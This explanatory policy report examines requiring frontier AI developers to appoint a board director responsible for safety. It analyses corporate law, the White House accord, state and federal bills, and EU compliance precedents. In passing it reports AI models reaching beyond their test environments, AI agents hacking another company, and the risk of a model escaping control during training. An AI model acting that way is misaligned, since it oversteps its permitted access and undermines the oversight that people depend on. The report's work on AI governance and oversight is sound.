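# Requiring AI companies to appoint a director responsible for AI safety

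## What a safety director is and what problem the requirement addresses

A safety director is a member of a company's board who is personally responsible for overseeing the safety of its AI systems. A law requiring one would apply to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety here means preventing severe harm, which could occur if a model helped criminals break into computer networks or make biological weapons, or if its developer lost control of it.

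The requirement responds to the complaint that the executives who gain from a fast release are often the ones who judge whether the model is safe enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the written safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that only three gave the board a real part in overseeing risk. One of the three, Anthropic, had no designated risk committee. In most of the companies, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. The grades cover only written policies, and the companies' conduct may be better or worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, alleges in *ARI's The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers have retreated from their safety commitments over the past year.

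### Boards, managers and the people in the room

Shareholders ordinarily elect a board of directors, a small group with authority over the company's managers. Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law is the usual reference point in the United States. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. In practice, the board hires and fires the top executives and sets long-term plans, while managers train the models, sign the contracts and write most of the reports that directors read. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* similarly says that the board of an AI company sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace senior executives.

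A director acting alone cannot give orders. Boards decide by majority vote, and Delaware's default rules require only a majority of the directors to be present, so three members of a seven-person board can make a decision when four attend. By default, a safety director therefore has one vote and a right to be heard. The same statute also lets a company's charter give one director more votes than the others, and lets the board delegate nearly all its powers to a committee of one director. A company could use these options, though the statute does not require it to, to create a stop authority, meaning a formal power to halt the training, internal use or release of a model.

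Executive directors also hold jobs at the company, most often as chief executive. An independent director has no job there and no material business tie to it, but courts also consider personal ties. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, the Delaware Supreme Court found reason to doubt one director's independence because of his decades at the company, his rise under the Kruse family and a local fundraising campaign that put his name on a building, according to Midpage's case summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*. The same problem could easily arise at AI companies. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article by Fan and Nguyen (2025), describes startups and their investors as a tight-knit community in which everyone knows of everyone else.

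Boards usually hand detailed work to committees of directors, such as the audit committee that oversees the accounts. A board observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but has no vote. Paul Christiano, for example, is an observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial company and a full director of the nonprofit foundation that controls it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

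### What directors owe, and to whom

Every director owes the company and its shareholders two basic duties. The duty of care requires informed decisions, and the duty of loyalty requires the director to act in good faith for the company rather than for herself. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. According to *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, they intervene only for gross negligence, and a company's charter may exempt directors from damages even then. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly if directors without a conflict of interest made it carefully and in good faith. Directors may also rely on their officers' reports, although the guide says they should read them critically.

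The law most relevant to a safety director is the oversight duty, which Delaware courts derive from the duty of loyalty. Since *Caremark*, directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system that brings appropriate information to the board "in a timely manner", wording that Mentzel and Barney quote in their commentary on the Blue Bell case. Blue Bell's products had been at the centre of a listeria outbreak. A shareholder sued, alleging that the board had no food-safety committee and no protocol for regular food-safety reports, and that its minutes contained no discussion of repeated positive tests. The defence pointed to the company's compliance with food regulations. According to the law firm Jones Day's note *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court answered that nominal compliance did not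 imply that the board itself had done any monitoring. The court let the suit go forward but did not hold the directors liable.

The Blue Bell ruling had nothing to do with AI, but dangerous behaviour by a frontier developer's models looks like a strong candidate for the same treatment. A safety director with a standing report on the board's agenda would be one natural way to meet the duty. That duty requires directors to find out about risks and respond in good faith, but it leaves them wide freedom to accept a lawful risk once they know about it.

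Directors have somewhat more freedom to put safety before profit in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit stated in its charter. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic both take this form. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may weigh outsiders' interests only so far as doing so serves the shareholders (Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction*, 2026). To justify delaying a profitable model, they would have to argue that the delay protected the company from, for example, lawsuits or a ruined reputation. Directors of a public benefit corporation can cite the danger to other people as a reason in itself.

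The public has few enforceable rights against a public benefit corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, can sue over how directors balance the interests involved. Directors meet their duty to balance those interests if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment could have approved it. In July 2026 a Delaware court applied that protection to the board of MPower, a student-loan company whose directors had accepted a rescue financing that heavily diluted existing shareholders. The plaintiffs lost because they challenged only the search for a better price and did not allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves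 about the other interests. Cooley advises boards to record in their minutes how they weighed all three interests.

A safety director could supply that part of the record at an AI company. But she would have the same balancing duty as the other directors, so her title would not make her a representative of the public, free to press for safety however much that harmed the company.

### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

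A named safety officer is an employee whom the company identifies as responsible for safety but who does not sit on the board. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed requiring each large developer to name a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for carrying out its safety framework. Such an officer sees the work directly but usually answers to a chief executive whose plans she may have to oppose.

An executive who also sits on the board has a management role and a vote on board decisions. Ilya Sutskever was both chief scientist and a director at OpenAI until November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days.

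OpenAI also had something close to an independent safety director in its early years. Holden Karnofsky joined its board in 2017, after Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he had founded, gave OpenAI $30 million. Fan and Nguyen report that he and one other board member oversaw the company's safety and governance work. A director who is independent when appointed may not remain so. Karnofsky resigned in 2021 over a potential conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to found Anthropic.

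A board safety committee gives the task to several directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began working independently in September 2024 with four members, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Senior managers brief the committee on major releases, which it can delay together with the full board, according to The Decoder's *New oversight committee gains power to delay OpenAI releases over safety concerns*. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a committee of three independent AI safety experts at every AI startup. Six companies have promised an independent board committee in a voluntary White House accord. A law could combine the arrangements, for example by making the safety director chair of such a committee.

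| Arrangement | Job at the company | Vote on the board | Who can ordinarily remove the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named safety officer | Yes | No | Senior managers or the board |
| Executive on the board | Yes | Yes | Senior managers or the board, from the job; shareholders, from the seat |
| Independent safety director | No | Yes | Shareholders |
| Board safety committee | None, if all members are independent | Yes, as directors | The board, from the committee; shareholders, from the seat |

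A company could appoint as its safety director a chief scientist who sits on the board and also runs model training. She would satisfy a law that required only a responsible person on the board, and she would probably know more about the models than any other director, but she would be overseeing her own work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) separates the roles that this appointment combines. A risk owner is the manager responsible for a particular risk; a chief risk officer runs the process of measuring and challenging risks but makes no risk decisions; the board oversees senior management; and auditors check the whole system. The chief scientist is a risk owner. If a training run fell behind schedule, she would be under pressure to finish it while also being responsible for asking whether to stop. The other directors would still depend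 on her account of the models, as they did before the appointment.

An executive director may not always side with speed. In the 2023 dispute at OpenAI, Sutskever was, according to one source, among those who favoured the company's nonprofit mission over commercialisation, although a later independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about safety. But outsiders cannot tell in advance which loyalty a director with both roles will put first. An independent director does not have this conflict but knows less about the company, since she must rely on what managers and staff tell her. Carter would separate the functions altogether, with one board to manage an AI company and another, on the German model, to oversee its technology.

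### The decisions at stake, and the pull of speed

A frontier developer has to decide whether to start or continue a training run, whether to use a new model internally before release, and whether to release it and with what safeguards. When something goes wrong, it has to decide what to shut down, whom to tell and when to resume. The danger can come before release, though release gets most of the attention. Campos and colleagues write that an AI system could escape control during training, whereas an aircraft's safety risks emerge once it flies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that in 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. A director who heard only about releases would have had no occasion to ask about those tests beforehand.

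Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the risk work before the final training run, partly because release deadlines later create commercial pressure to compromise. Isabelle Ferreras doubts that a board is the right body to oversee this work. She argues that AI firms constantly make and remake decisions about means and ends, so they need deliberation that includes workers each time, rather than presenting the directors with one choice among others. Her objection is stronger for the many small choices inside a training run than for a major release, which managers can plausibly bring to a board meeting.

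Competition can lead companies to neglect safety even when nobody is reckless. When a company delays a release, customers soon sign with a rival and investors grow impatient. The harm that the delay might prevent is uncertain, and most of it would fall on people outside the company. Fan and Nguyen date the present race to the launch of ChatGPT, which drew over 100 million users in two months. A company that slowed down alone would lose business and might prevent no harm, since a rival could release a similar model anyway. Requiring every frontier developer to appoint a safety director would ease this pressure a little, because each board would know that its rivals had one too. The requirement would not set how long any company had to wait before a release, and it might not cover developers in other countries.

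### Three claims, and what would count for or against them

Supporters of a safety director can make three separate claims, and a study that bears out one of them may leave the others untouched.

One argument for requiring a safety director is that the board would learn more about risk. Campos and colleagues warn that incentives to report good news at each level of management can leave senior leaders with a small fraction of the information they need. A director with time, expertise and direct access to safety staff might learn what managers leave out. Board papers would support this argument if they reported test results, near misses and staff objections earlier and in more detail than before, and soon enough to change a decision.

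The other directors' knowledge matters as much as the safety director's. Gesser, Juergens and Regner (2026) caution in *Board Oversight of AI* that other directors may defer to a designated AI expert, argue less and lose the incentive to learn about AI themselves. The three are law firm partners and offer no data. They are also writing about companies in general and think very few need such an expert, but a frontier developer is about as clear an exception as one could find. Still, the requirement could fail in the way they describe if a board gains a well-informed safety director but asks fewer questions than it used to.

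The answerability claim is that a particular person would have to account for what the board did about safety. When the whole board shares the task, each member can assume that someone else is doing it. The claim would gain support if, after a failure, investigators could establish what information the director had received and what she had done about it, and if she then had to explain herself or give up her seat. It would lose support if she took the blame for the chief executive's decision, or if nobody faced consequences. Delaware law already gives directors so much protection that the title would probably add little legal exposure unless the new statute attached a penalty to it. Directors currently owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so if the aim is accountability to the public, the statute would also have to make her answerable to a regulator.

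The claim that the director would advocate for safety when the company decides on a release is the most ambitious and the hardest to check. Evidence for it would include releases that the company delayed, narrowed or cancelled after the director objected, especially if comparable developers without such a director released similar models. Unanimous votes prove little either way, because managers may have fixed a problem beforehand to avoid an objection, or the director may have given up objecting. Successive drafts of the release plan would help distinguish these cases. If the plan gained safeguards after the director saw it and before the vote, she probably had some influence. Repeated recorded objections followed by unchanged releases would be strong evidence against the claim.

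The decision to release a model may also never reach the safety director. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final judgment on whether a model is safe enough to release, though the safety committee can intervene. The law scholar Kevin Frazier, asked about Anthropic's prospectus, could not recall an explicit requirement that such questions go to the board. In a company arranged that way, a safety director could vote only on what someone chose to bring to a board meeting.

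## AI laws and agreements that assign responsibility for safety

A limited news search found no law or bill that would require a frontier developer to make one member of its board responsible for AI safety. Lawmakers have mostly relied on published safety plans, outside auditors and government agencies instead. The closest existing commitment is a voluntary accord with the White House, in which six companies have promised that an independent board committee, rather than a single director, will oversee their safety controls. The closest proposal is Fan and Nguyen's expert committee. Anthropic once suggested that the law should make companies name a responsible officer, and an early version of New York's AI law had a similar clause, but neither proposal would have required that person to sit on the board.

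A legal text shows what a company had to do or said it would do, but not whether the company did it or made better decisions as a result. A company can comply with a requirement to have a committee by setting up one that meets once a year and does nothing of substance. There is also hardly any record to examine yet, because New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the target date for the White House companies' committees to meet is the end of that month.

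### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and then an external auditor or evaluator does too. Finally, each company will "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The committee oversees the internal teams and the auditors, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

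This would partly solve the information problem, because a chief executive has less opportunity to soften bad news if the auditor and the internal team both report to directors. But the committee's job begins once somebody has identified an issue, and the clause does not mention approving a training run or a release. It also does not require the committee to include anyone who understands AI. The word "designate" seems to let a company give the work to an existing committee, such as the audit committee, whose members may know far more about accounts than about AI models. The clause also does not make any individual accountable for reading the difficult reports.

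Mondaq's legal commentary *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no penalties or government certification and puts no agency in charge of supervising compliance. The accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and what exactly they should test. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

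The accord could still affect lawsuits over directors' duty of oversight. Once a board committee has received an auditor's warning, its members can hardly claim ignorance, so a shareholder who sued them after a disaster would probably have a stronger case than if no committee had existed.

On 3 December 2026, officials and the companies set deadlines, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. They are also to announce a process for putting their internal controls in place by that date. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet and review its compliance with the accord by then.

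The accord's wording is weakest on board oversight. The companies agreed to hire an auditor, but they will only aim to hold a committee meeting. A company without a suitable committee could hire its auditor a month before the directors first meet, so managers would probably choose the auditor whose reports the directors need to check on those managers. Reviewing compliance with the accord is also a narrower task than overseeing safety. A committee could confirm that the company has a team, an auditor and a set of controls without considering whether it should release its next model. The accord would allow a determined committee to do much more.

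### Naming an officer

Anthropic's July 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* is a two-page outline for legislators. It would require the largest developers to write a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks that identifies the officer primarily responsible for carrying it out. The plan would also describe how employees can raise concerns and what protects them from retaliation. Before releasing a model, the company would have to confirm that it had put the plan into practice. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, though the company would have 30 days to correct them.

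With a named officer, a regulator would know whom to call, and people inside the company would know who was responsible for the plan. But the outline gives the officer no authority over a release and no direct line to the board, and it does not make her personally liable for a violation. The company also writes the plan itself. If the plan sets a lax threshold for dangerous capabilities, an officer who applies it faithfully would have met her legal duty. A safety director could at least argue at a board meeting that the threshold was wrong, and vote accordingly.

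Anthropic has since circulated a longer draft bill in Congress, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described in October 2026, drawing on reporting by Politico. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, lists tests, safety plans, public reports, whistleblower protection and incident reports. It does not mention a responsible officer, though a short summary could easily omit a minor clause. If Anthropic has dropped the officer, its proposal now relies mainly on outside evaluators whose warnings can lead to a court order, which is a much stronger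 check than an employee who reports to the chief executive.

New York made a similar change. An earlier version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required a developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", according to The National Law Review. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, then signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

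The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not include the senior-personnel clause. A large developer must now publish a framework describing, among other things, its "internal governance practices", a phrase the act does not define. It must also give a new state office the names and details of three contacts responsible for answering the government's inquiries. They need not be senior, and the office may not publish their contact information. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, but it need not say who makes that decision.

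Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment brought the act closer to California's law and may make it easier for large developers to comply with both. Legislators may have removed the senior-personnel clause only to match California's law more closely, so its removal is weak evidence that they thought naming someone was a bad idea.

### California, Illinois and the European Union

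California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Under this approach, the state has little reason to dictate who in the company should be in charge of safety.

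SB 53 protects some of the people a safety director would depend on. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described the bill as protecting employees who report certain risks or violations. It also said the bill requires companies to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Engineers will more readily tell a director what their managers have left out if the company cannot punish them for it. The director herself might have no such protection, because an independent director is not an employee. Shareholders could also decline to re-elect her.

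*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, with analysis up to June 2026. All nine require or commit developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce the risks of their models. Most also protect whistleblowers, although New York's act does not. Illinois's recently approved SB 315 goes further by requiring third-party evaluation. Drafts of the New York and California laws also required it, but legislators removed the requirement before the governors signed them.

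CSIS also found that the European Union's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models cover more models and more kinds of harm than any current US state law. American bills define a catastrophe by its scale, typically more than 50 or 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage. They focus on weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most also include loss of control over the model. The European rules add societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. Legislators creating a safety director would have to choose between definitions like these. The wider definition would give the director grounds to object to many more decisions, but she might spend most of her time on complaints and compliance questions and have little left for the rare events that could kill thousands of people.

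California has since moved towards stricter control. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations by the state's Government Operations Agency and four outside experts. Under these proposals, the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. None of the proposals listed in the announcement gives company directors a role.

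Newsom complained that federal policy allows "the fox to guard the henhouse". Someone who agrees with him may well think that a safety director, elected by the shareholders like any other director, would still leave the industry policing itself. But a safety director would work well alongside a binding state standard, because the standard would outlaw some of the risks that directors are now free to accept. The other directors would find it much harder to outvote her if she told them that a release would break the law than if she said she was worried about it.

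A separate California bill, state senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act, would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report the spending publicly and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would place more duties on larger developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Large developers, which have revenues above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years,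 would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit. The largest, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would have to retain a licensed verification organisation that could see their unredacted records at any time.

Under the bill, the outside verification organisation would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A board would otherwise make a similar judgment when deciding on a release. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one, renewable if the danger persists.

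The summary from Trahan's office doesn't mention a responsible officer or director. However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, requires a large developer's framework to cover "internal governance practices", the same phrase used in New York's legislation.

A safety director would still have work to do. The secretary's emergency power applies only when there is a present or impending danger of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. Most of the concerns that safety staff raise will fall well short of that threshold or be too uncertain to prove. A director can ask for another month of testing just because the results look odd. Someone on the board also has to read the outside organisation's assessments and press managers to act on them before matters reach the secretary.

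Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December. OpenAI supports the independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

None of the other federal proposals that WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes in detail would place requirements on company boards either. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their systems. Another bill would have a federal standards agency develop methods for tracking and controlling AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative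 Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI.

| Text | Whom the company must name | Seat on the board | Powers and protection | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | A committee, but no individual | Yes | Receives reports from internal teams and auditors; ensures that the company fixes problems | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | An officer responsible for the safety plan | Not required | No stated power over releases; the plan must describe protection for employees who raise concerns | Civil penalties for material violations, with 30 days to put them right |
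| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Three contacts for government inquiries | Not required | None stated | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No one, according to the official summary | Not required | Outsiders hold the powers: verification organisations can inspect records, and the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order, with criminal liability if wilful |
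| California's 2026 recommendations | No one, according to the governor's announcement | Not required | Outsiders hold the powers: independent testers examine models, and the state can order a shutdown | Emergency shutdown |

### How a board requirement could enter these laws

From January 2027, a large developer will be able to partly bind itself to having a safety director, because the New York State Legislature's act will penalise developers that fail to comply with their own published frameworks. If a company promised in its framework that an independent safety director would review every major release, and then released a model without her review, New York's attorney general could seek a penalty. The penalty would be small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the rule's $500 million threshold. The company could also drop the promise by amending its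 framework and publishing a justification within 30 days. But having to explain publicly why it no longer wanted a director to review its releases might deter it more than the fine.

The FRONTIER Act would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which must cover every topic the bill lists, including internal governance practices. The under secretary could perhaps require each company to state which director oversees safety. It is much less clear that the rule could force a company to create a new board seat, because Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as narrow. The verification organisations could apply less formal pressure. They would assess a company's governance as well as its technical safeguards, so one of them might conclude that a board without anyone competent to read its reports was a weakness.

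States might still have some room to act if the bill passed. It would bar them from imposing new duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, or incident reporting, a list that doesn't include board composition. But if a state's law also required the safety director to inform a regulator, a developer could argue that it imposed a prohibited reporting duty. A New York or California law about board seats could also face a legal challenge that a disclosure law would avoid, because the rules about boards usually come from the state where a company is incorporated, often Delaware. Fan and Nguyen would use corporate law to create their expert committee, which would avoid this problem if the company's state of incorporation adopted the requirement.

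CSIS found that the most demanding proposals had failed while modest ones resembling existing industry practice had passed. Requiring a safety director looks modest by this standard, especially now that six companies have promised a board committee. CSIS also concluded that mandatory shutdown mechanisms had lost support, but shutdown powers have appeared in the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and California's recommendations since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another technology company, in July 2026. A legislator who wanted to give a safety director stop authority might therefore meet less resistance than CSIS's findings suggest.

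The accord's signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify" its measures in law. Doing so could be the easiest route, since the companies would find it hard to object to a duty they say they have already taken on. A law that copied the clause unchanged would make the committee compulsory but would not make any single director responsible. Legislators could change that by requiring the committee to have a chair who is personally responsible for overseeing safety.

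## How the office could be designed

A law could make one director personally responsible for AI safety without specifying who chooses her, which documents she sees and whether she can delay a release. Those details probably matter more than the title. The European Union has already made rules on many of them for two other offices, the data protection officer and the compliance function of the largest online platforms, and its privacy regulators have surveyed how data protection officers fare in practice. Neither office includes a board seat, so the comparison is most useful for the rules on independence, information and dismissal.

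### Lessons from European compliance offices

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a data protection officer at public bodies and at companies whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. Under Articles 37 to 39, the officer advises the organisation on its duties, monitors whether it meets them and acts as the regulator's contact point. The organisation may not tell her how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it, and she reports directly to the highest level of management. But she has very little power, because she cannot issue instructions. She is also not responsible for data protection herself, according to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*.

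The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators. They gathered 17,490 replies from organisations and data protection officers for the EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). A shorter summary, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), calls the results encouraging. Most officers said that they had the means to do their job, received no instructions on how to do it and saw their advice followed quite well.

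The full figures give some reason for doubt. About 86% of the replies came from organisations, which were describing their own compliance. On average, 55% of organisations said their officer always had enough information, but only 40% of the officers who replied said the same. Some of that gap may reflect differences between countries, because most regulators surveyed only one of the two groups. The questionnaire covered the officers' working conditions, so it did not measure whether having an officer made anyone's data safer.

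Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires a team instead. According to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, which reproduces the text, the largest platforms and search engines must set up a compliance function of one or more officers, including a head. It must be independent of the company's operations and have "sufficient authority, stature and resources" and access to the company's management body. Prighter's *Investigate, Enforcement and Monitoring powers* reproduces almost identical wording from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for dominant digital companies. A team can oversee more work than one person and keeps working when somebody leaves. But a company can argue for years about what counts as "sufficient", and if several officers share the work, outsiders may again struggle to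 tell which of them let a problem through.

The closest precedent for a safety director is in EU law on money laundering. Better Regulation's *Article 11 Compliance functions* (2024) reproduces a rule that requires banks and other covered firms to appoint one member of the management body as "compliance manager", responsible for ensuring that the firm obeys the regulation. The compliance manager must belong to the management body "in its management function", meaning the people who run the company rather than those who supervise them, so the precedent is for appointing an insider at board level.

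### Which companies, and which board

Legislators could define the companies covered by their size, by the computing power they use or by what their models can do. Size is the easiest to check. The FRONTIER Act, for example, reserves most of its duties for developers with high revenues and AI spending, which can easily afford another director. But a size threshold would miss a small firm that cheaply reproduced the abilities of a leading model. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would cover that firm, but somebody would have to test its model before anyone knew whether the law applied.

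Fan and Nguyen would avoid the gap by covering every AI startup. But at a company of ten people, the founders usually are the board, and an outside director with her own budget would be expensive for a small gain in safety. A spending threshold looks like a better start, with a power for the regulator to add a smaller company whose model proves dangerous. The law would need to state clearly who is covered. The EDPB reports that several public bodies wrongly believed the GDPR's requirement to appoint a data protection officer did not apply to them, and 12 respondents in seven countries admitted that they had no officer although the law required one.

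A frontier developer may also belong to a larger group. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so a safety director on DeepMind's own board might follow the research closely but have no say when Alphabet puts a model into its search engine. The GDPR allows one data protection officer to serve several companies in a group, and more than a third of the replies to the EDPB's survey described an officer shared by several organisations. A safety director needs a seat on whichever board can overrule the managers who release the model. At the parent company, however, AI safety would have to compete for time with everything else the group does.

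### Appointment and removal

Under the usual rules, shareholders can remove directors, so a founder who controlled most of the votes could dismiss the safety director meant to check him. Even where ownership is more widely spread, the board normally nominates candidates, and a chief executive with loyal colleagues can influence its choice.

The law could have the independent directors nominate the safety director. This would be easy to arrange, although the chief executive may have helped pick those directors. If a regulator had to approve the candidate, it could screen out people who were plainly unqualified, but a hostile government could use the same power to punish a company it disliked. If an outside body appointed the safety director, she would owe her seat to nobody at the company, but the other directors might treat her as an inspector and make decisions before she arrived. The most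 workable mix is probably nomination by the independent directors, with the regulator able to reject a candidate only for lack of expertise or independence.

Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, address how firmly the law should protect someone in such a post from dismissal. *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022) concerned a woman who was both head of legal affairs and data protection officer at a German company. Less than six months after she took the second role, the company gave her notice in a reorganisation that would move the work to outside contractors. The GDPR forbids companies to dismiss data protection officers for performing their tasks. German law goes further and requires just cause for any dismissal, and the lower German courts held that a reorganisation did not qualify. The Court of Justice accepted the stricter German rule on condition that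 it did not keep in post an officer who lacked the qualifications or failed to do the job. In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the court added that the rule must not protect officers whose conflicts of interest prevent them from acting independently.

An AI law could do the same by giving the safety director a fixed term of perhaps four years and allowing earlier removal only for incapacity, serious neglect or a conflict of interest. A 2019 settlement with US regulators similarly made it harder to remove the members of Facebook's privacy committee. The *Leistritz* case suggests that the AI law should also cover less direct ways of sidelining the director, because a company that could not dismiss her might instead abolish her seat in a reorganisation, cut her fee or move her work to another committee.

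Strong protection could leave shareholders stuck for years with a director who was hard-working and honest but had poor judgment. A fixed term limits how long that lasts. The law could require both sides to send the regulator their reasons if the company removed her early. She could then contradict the company if it claimed she had left by choice. Two smaller suggestions from the EDPB would help in such a dispute: a letter of engagement that sets out the officer's duties and working conditions, and a right for her to collect evidence of interference.

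### Expertise, pay and shares

A safety director who cannot follow a technical argument will have to trust the managers she oversees. The law could therefore require experience in testing AI models, or accept a background in another dangerous industry, such as nuclear power or aviation. An AI researcher would more easily notice that a test was too easy, while someone who had run a nuclear plant might be better at noticing that managers had begun to explain away every bad result. Few people have first-hand knowledge of frontier models, and most of them have worked for one of the developers or have friends who do, so strict requirements for expertise make strict requirements for independence harder to meet.

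The GDPR requires in general terms that every data protection officer have "expert knowledge" of data protection rules, but in the median country in the EDPB's survey, only 75% of respondents said that the job required it. Most officers received 24 hours of training a year or less. A safety director's knowledge would go out of date much faster than a privacy lawyer's, which is a reason to choose somebody who still does technical work and to give her time to continue it.

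Companies often pay directors in shares, and supporters argue that a director who owns some will take care not to ruin the company. But she can lose no more than her shares are worth, while a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could do far more damage than the whole company is worth. She would therefore share fully in the profit from a fast release but bear only a small part of the loss in the worst case. A fixed cash fee and a ban on owning shares in the developer would remove this bias. The ban should also cover the developer's rivals, since a director who owned shares in a competitor would gain from delays.

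Some good candidates would turn down the job on these terms, or would be unable to sell their shares in an unlisted company. The law could give them a year to sell or let an independent trustee hold the shares, though a trustee would not entirely remove the temptation, because the owner would still know what was in the trust. EU rules for investment firms are more flexible. According to Matheson's *MiFID Compliance Function Assessment Checklist* (2026), a firm can claim an exemption from the conditions on compliance staff's pay, or let those staff take part in the activities they monitor, if it documents why its size and complexity justify this. That makes sense for a small brokerage, but a frontier developer could hardly argue that its business was too small or simple to need the full rule.

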